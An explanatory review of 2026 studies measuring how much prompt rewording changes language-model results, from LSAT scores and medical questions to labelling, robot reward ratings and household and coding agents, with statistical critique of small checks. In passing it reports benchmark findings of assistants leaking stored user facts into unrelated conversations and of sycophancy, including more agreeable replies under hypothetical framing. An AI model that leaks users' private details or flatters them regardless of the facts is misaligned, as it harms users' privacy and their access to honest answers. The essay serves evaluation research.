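Recent models should be less sensitive to wording than the models of 2023, because developers now train for stability across rewordings. Most checks published in 2026 are consistent with this, at least for exam questions. But many of them use too few items to reliably detect a moderate effect, and several change more than the wording.

### Three prompts for a law school exam

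The strongest evidence comes from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice exam that American law schools use. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models released in 2025, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each model received the same questions with three prompts. The first was a plain request for the answer. The second described the model as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and set out a method, such as giving a reason for eliminating each wrong option. The third allowed only the letter of the answer. Ku used 77 questions from April 2025, which are newer than the models' training data, and 1,037 older ones.

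Cochran's Q test checks whether accuracy differs between the three prompts by more than chance would explain. Like McNemar's test, it uses only the questions whose result changed. With three prompts, the formula comes down to

Q = 3S / d

Here d is the number of questions that the model got right under one or two of the three prompts, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each prompt's number of correct answers and the average of the three. A Q above 5.99 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. GPT-5's results on the older questions fit totals of 1,025, 1,023 and 1,022 correct answers, which make S 4.67. Its Q was 0.93, so d must be only about 15 out of 1,037 questions.

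No model's Q was significant on the older questions, but the prompt may still have had an effect, because a test can miss a real difference when it has few questions or when the model often changes its answers. On the 77 new questions, for example, the smallest model scored 55.8 per cent with the first prompt and 50.6 with the other two, but this five-point gap was not significant (p = 0.61).

To claim "no effect", a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other, and rejects this assumption only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. Ku chose a margin of 2 percentage points and ran nine comparisons per model, apparently each of the three pairs of prompts on the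 whole exam and on each of its two sections.

| Model | Bare question (%) | Expert role and method (%) | Letter only (%) | Equivalence tests passed, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 5 |
| QwQ 32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 | 4 |
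| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 0 |

QwQ's averages are as steady as GPT-5's, but it passed fewer than half of the tests because its results changed on more questions. The standard error of a difference between two prompts is roughly the square root of the number of questions whose result changed, divided by the total number of questions. For GPT-5, this is about √10 / 1,037, or 0.3 points, so the confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 0.5 points. For the 7B model, the published Q implies that the result changed on nearly 400 questions across the three prompts, or about 265 for an average pair. Its interval is plus or minus 2.6 points, so it would have failed on the whole exam even if its accuracy had been identical under all three prompts.

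Most of the changes in the 7B model's answers are probably not due to the prompt. When Ku sent it the same prompt five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 35 per cent of the older questions, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-5.

A margin of 2 points is generous for GPT-5, which gets 98.8 per cent right. Its error rate could more than double, from 1.2 to 3 per cent, and the change would still be within the margin. The models may also have memorised some of the older questions, though Ku points out that the strong models did about as well on the new ones.

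The three prompts are not paraphrases, since they differ in the role, the method and the form of the answer. If such large changes make no difference, a small rewording probably makes none either, although the effects of a helpful role and an unhelpful method could have cancelled out. Turning off the models' reasoning had a larger effect than any prompt, and lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4's by 2.5. Telling a model to reason step by step makes little difference if it already does so.

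### Checks with fifty samples or ten pairs

Many benchmarks of 2026 include a small rewording check to show that their main result does not depend on the wording. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants misuse what they remember about a user. One part of the benchmark tests for leakage, where the assistant brings a stored fact into an unrelated conversation. The researchers reworded the user's question in 50 samples and left the system's instructions unchanged.

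| Leakage failures (%) | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68 | 76 |

Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that the failures do not depend on the wording. With 50 samples, though, the check can rule out only large effects. A failure rate of 68 per cent has a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50), or 6.6 points. The uncertainty about the change depends on how many samples switched between passing and failing. If 12 of Gemini's samples switched, its 8-point rise would have a standard error of √12 / 50, or about 7 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 22.

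It rules out the ones that would have undermined the benchmark. When the researchers gave the models another sample's memories instead, leakage rates fell from between 4 and 60 per cent to between 2 and 20 per cent.

The scoring rule also hides some changes, because a sample counts as a failure if any of three replies fails. If a rewording lowers a model's failure rate per reply from 80 to 60 per cent on a question, the chance of at least one failure in three replies falls only from 99 to 94 per cent (1 − 0.2³ and 1 − 0.4³). This matters most in the benchmark's test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate there was 100 per cent with both wordings, so the check could not have detected even a large improvement.

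A check on moral questions also used few items. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict on both wordings for nine or ten of the dilemmas, with its reasoning mode on or off. But even agreement on all ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 74 per cent (0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05). Many of the dilemmas may also have been easy. Without reasoning, all five models agreed with each other on 79 of the 100 scenarios in the full set, and rewording those is unlikely to change a model's verdict.

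*When Protection Overrides Consequences* reports a larger check, in which the 262 rewritten questions that passed its filters produced no statistically reliable shift across four models. Each model also answered every original question four times, which gives an idea of how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning off, made the same choice all four times on 92 per cent of the questions. GLM 5.3 Flash did so on 62 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 82 per cent at its highest. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated one wording in JudgeSense to allow for this variation.

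### When a new framing is a new request

In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing how much rewording affects measures of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. They used only seven original prompts (two for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy) and 26 variations of each, ranging from typing errors to changes of tone and framing. They tested 14 models, running each original 20 times and each variation four times. Repeats reduce the influence of chance on the results, but they cannot show whether an effect would hold for other prompts.

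A variation that raised one model's score often lowered another's, and changes were not reliably smaller for more capable models or milder variations. On sycophancy, nearly every model's score changed more under the variations than when the team repeated the same prompt, so wording probably had some effect. The evidence for an effect on honesty and persuasion was weaker.

One variation, presenting the request as hypothetical, did consistently make replies more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend. The result needs to be replicated, because 26 variations on three tests give 78 comparisons, and about four would look significant by chance alone.

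Even if the effect is real, it may not be instruction sensitivity. In an invented example, one person asks "Should I leave my job to sell candles?" and another writes "Suppose I left my job to sell candles. How could I make it work?" The second person has not asked whether the plan is wise, so a more encouraging reply may be appropriate. A hypothetical framing can change what counts as a good answer, so it is not always a paraphrase. It can still be worth testing, since a model that drops a necessary warning whenever someone writes "suppose" has a fault, but the score for this framing should not be included in an average over paraphrases.

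### Examples, reasoning and medical synonyms

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) also tests rewording alongside other prompt changes. It audits small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, using five versions of each prompt. One version rewords the prompt, and the other four reorder the instructions, add three worked examples, request step-by-step reasoning, or leave the task implicit.

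A scoring failure explains the large drop in accuracy when the prompt asked for reasoning. On ARC's harder questions, measured accuracy fell by 72 to 88 per cent of its usual level in all five of the main models. The scoring program read only the first character of the reply, and a model that reasons first tends to begin with a word like "Looking". Qwen2.5 7B averaged 89.7 per cent with the other versions of the prompt and 10.4 with this one, but it scored 89.6 when the researchers had it add a final letter to the same reasoning. Hua and colleagues found the same kind of scoring failure, and here the researchers could demonstrate it by rescoring the replies.

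The audit's main measure of robustness is the gap between the best and worst scores on the other four versions. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the gap was 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B, 50 for Mistral 7B and 91.6 for a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model therefore scored below 9 per cent with at least one version, where guessing would get about 50, probably because the scoring program could not parse its replies. Because the gap also covers worked examples and implicit requests, it does not isolate the effect of rewording.

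Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relation between this gap and a model's size. With only ten models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) changed the words and sentence structure of medical exam questions. GPT-3.5's share of valid replies fell from 99 per cent to 96 when the vocabulary changed and to 94 when the structure changed. Four other models, including Llama 3 and BioBERT, showed similar declines. Alkaeed defines the measure as the share of valid replies but later calls it accuracy, so it is unclear how many diagnoses changed.

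These modest losses don't support the study's warning that minor rewording makes medical models dangerous. Some rewordings are also faulty. One replaces "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument. The program chose synonyms by embedding similarity, which Alkaeed acknowledges is a weakness. The models are also too old for us to conclude much about medical use in 2026 from these results.

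### Labels and ratings

Borderline judgements remain sensitive to wording in newer models, as JudgeSense showed for model judges. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label work tasks by their exposure to automation. GPT-5.4 then reworded the labelling prompt three times, keeping every threshold and permitted value. On a sample of 1,000 tasks, 84 to 89 per cent kept their original label of exposed or not exposed. Most changes were between neighbouring levels of exposure, but a researcher who counts exposed jobs needs the boundary between exposed and not exposed to be stable. The sample had equal numbers from every level, so it may contain a higher proportion of borderline tasks than the full set.

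*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) measures how often models give contradictory scores when they rate the same robot recording against equivalent written instructions. Reasoning did not reliably help, since it reduced contradictions in GPT-5.1 but increased them in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to produce more contradictions than smaller ones in the same family. Across 11 models, those with more contradictions were also worse at picking the attempt that had made the most progress (a correlation of 0.88). A robot trained on such scores could therefore learn from the wrong attempts.

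### Agents that find objects and fix software

The largest recent losses come from agents built on small language models. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,554 paraphrases of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent searches rooms and moves objects. Every model they tested lost between 21 and 52 per cent of its original success rate. A 7B agent trained on ALFWorld's fixed templates dropped from 95.8 to 61.8 per cent, while Qwen3 14B, which had no such training, dropped from 82.1 to 60.1 per cent. The trained agent's lead therefore shrank from 13.7 percentage points to 1.7.

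The wording of the action mattered little, as long as it remained a request. Most of the loss came from new names for the objects, as when "put a book in sidetable" became "put a novel in the end table". The trained 7B agents could match nearly 80 per cent of the new names to the right objects when they saw a full list, but during the task they often left the object where it was. With the original name, they took a visible target on more than 90 per cent of the steps where they could, but with a synonym the trained agents of both sizes did so on only 20 to 56 per cent. Adding a program that replaced the new name with the label of the closest match among the objects seen so far raised the 7B agent's success from 61.8 to 77.4 per cent.

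This looks like template recognition, but part of it may be reasonable behaviour. A novel is a kind of book, and an agent that has seen only a "book" cannot be sure the next drawer doesn't hold a "novel". Some other paraphrases are even looser. An agent could take "Is the book in the sidetable yet?" as a question and answer it.

Coding agents seem much less sensitive to style. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote 381 formal descriptions of software problems in the casual style that developers use for 87 per cent of their requests to coding agents. The rewrites kept all the information, including code and error messages. Averaged over four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of bugs fixed did not change, and success on requests for new features fell by 1.8 points. None of the eight differences (two per model) was significant. Removing the description of how the software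 should behave lowered the share of bugs fixed by 8 points.

That contrast helps explain why models can seem more sensitive in everyday use than in a test with careful paraphrases, since people's requests differ in what they leave out as well as in how they are phrased. A smaller result in *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that forecasts time series, is consistent with this. Rewording the rules for using the agent's tools changed accuracy by less than 2 points in each of three subject areas, raising it in two and lowering it in one.

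### What the evidence supports

The choice of prompt now has little effect on the average scores of strong reasoning models on exam questions with one correct answer, so a benchmark limited to such models and questions gains little from testing a hundred wordings. Small open models often change their individual answers, even when the wording stays the same, and a few fail badly under particular prompts, sometimes only because the scoring program cannot parse the reply.

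Wording still affects ratings and labels, even with strong models. The evidence on honesty, sycophancy and moral judgement is limited and suggests only that very large effects are unlikely in the models tested. For agents, changing the style of an instruction seems to matter much less than changing the name the agent uses for an object. However, the household results cover only models with up to 24 billion parameters, and the coding study left out the leading models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

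Nobody has yet shown that a strong agent scores equivalently under strict paraphrases, and showing it would take a large test. If a tenth of the tasks changed result between two wordings, a test would need about 2,100 tasks to have a good chance of showing that the scores differ by less than 2 percentage points. For a margin of 5 points, it would need about 340, slightly fewer than the 381 in *RealSWE*.
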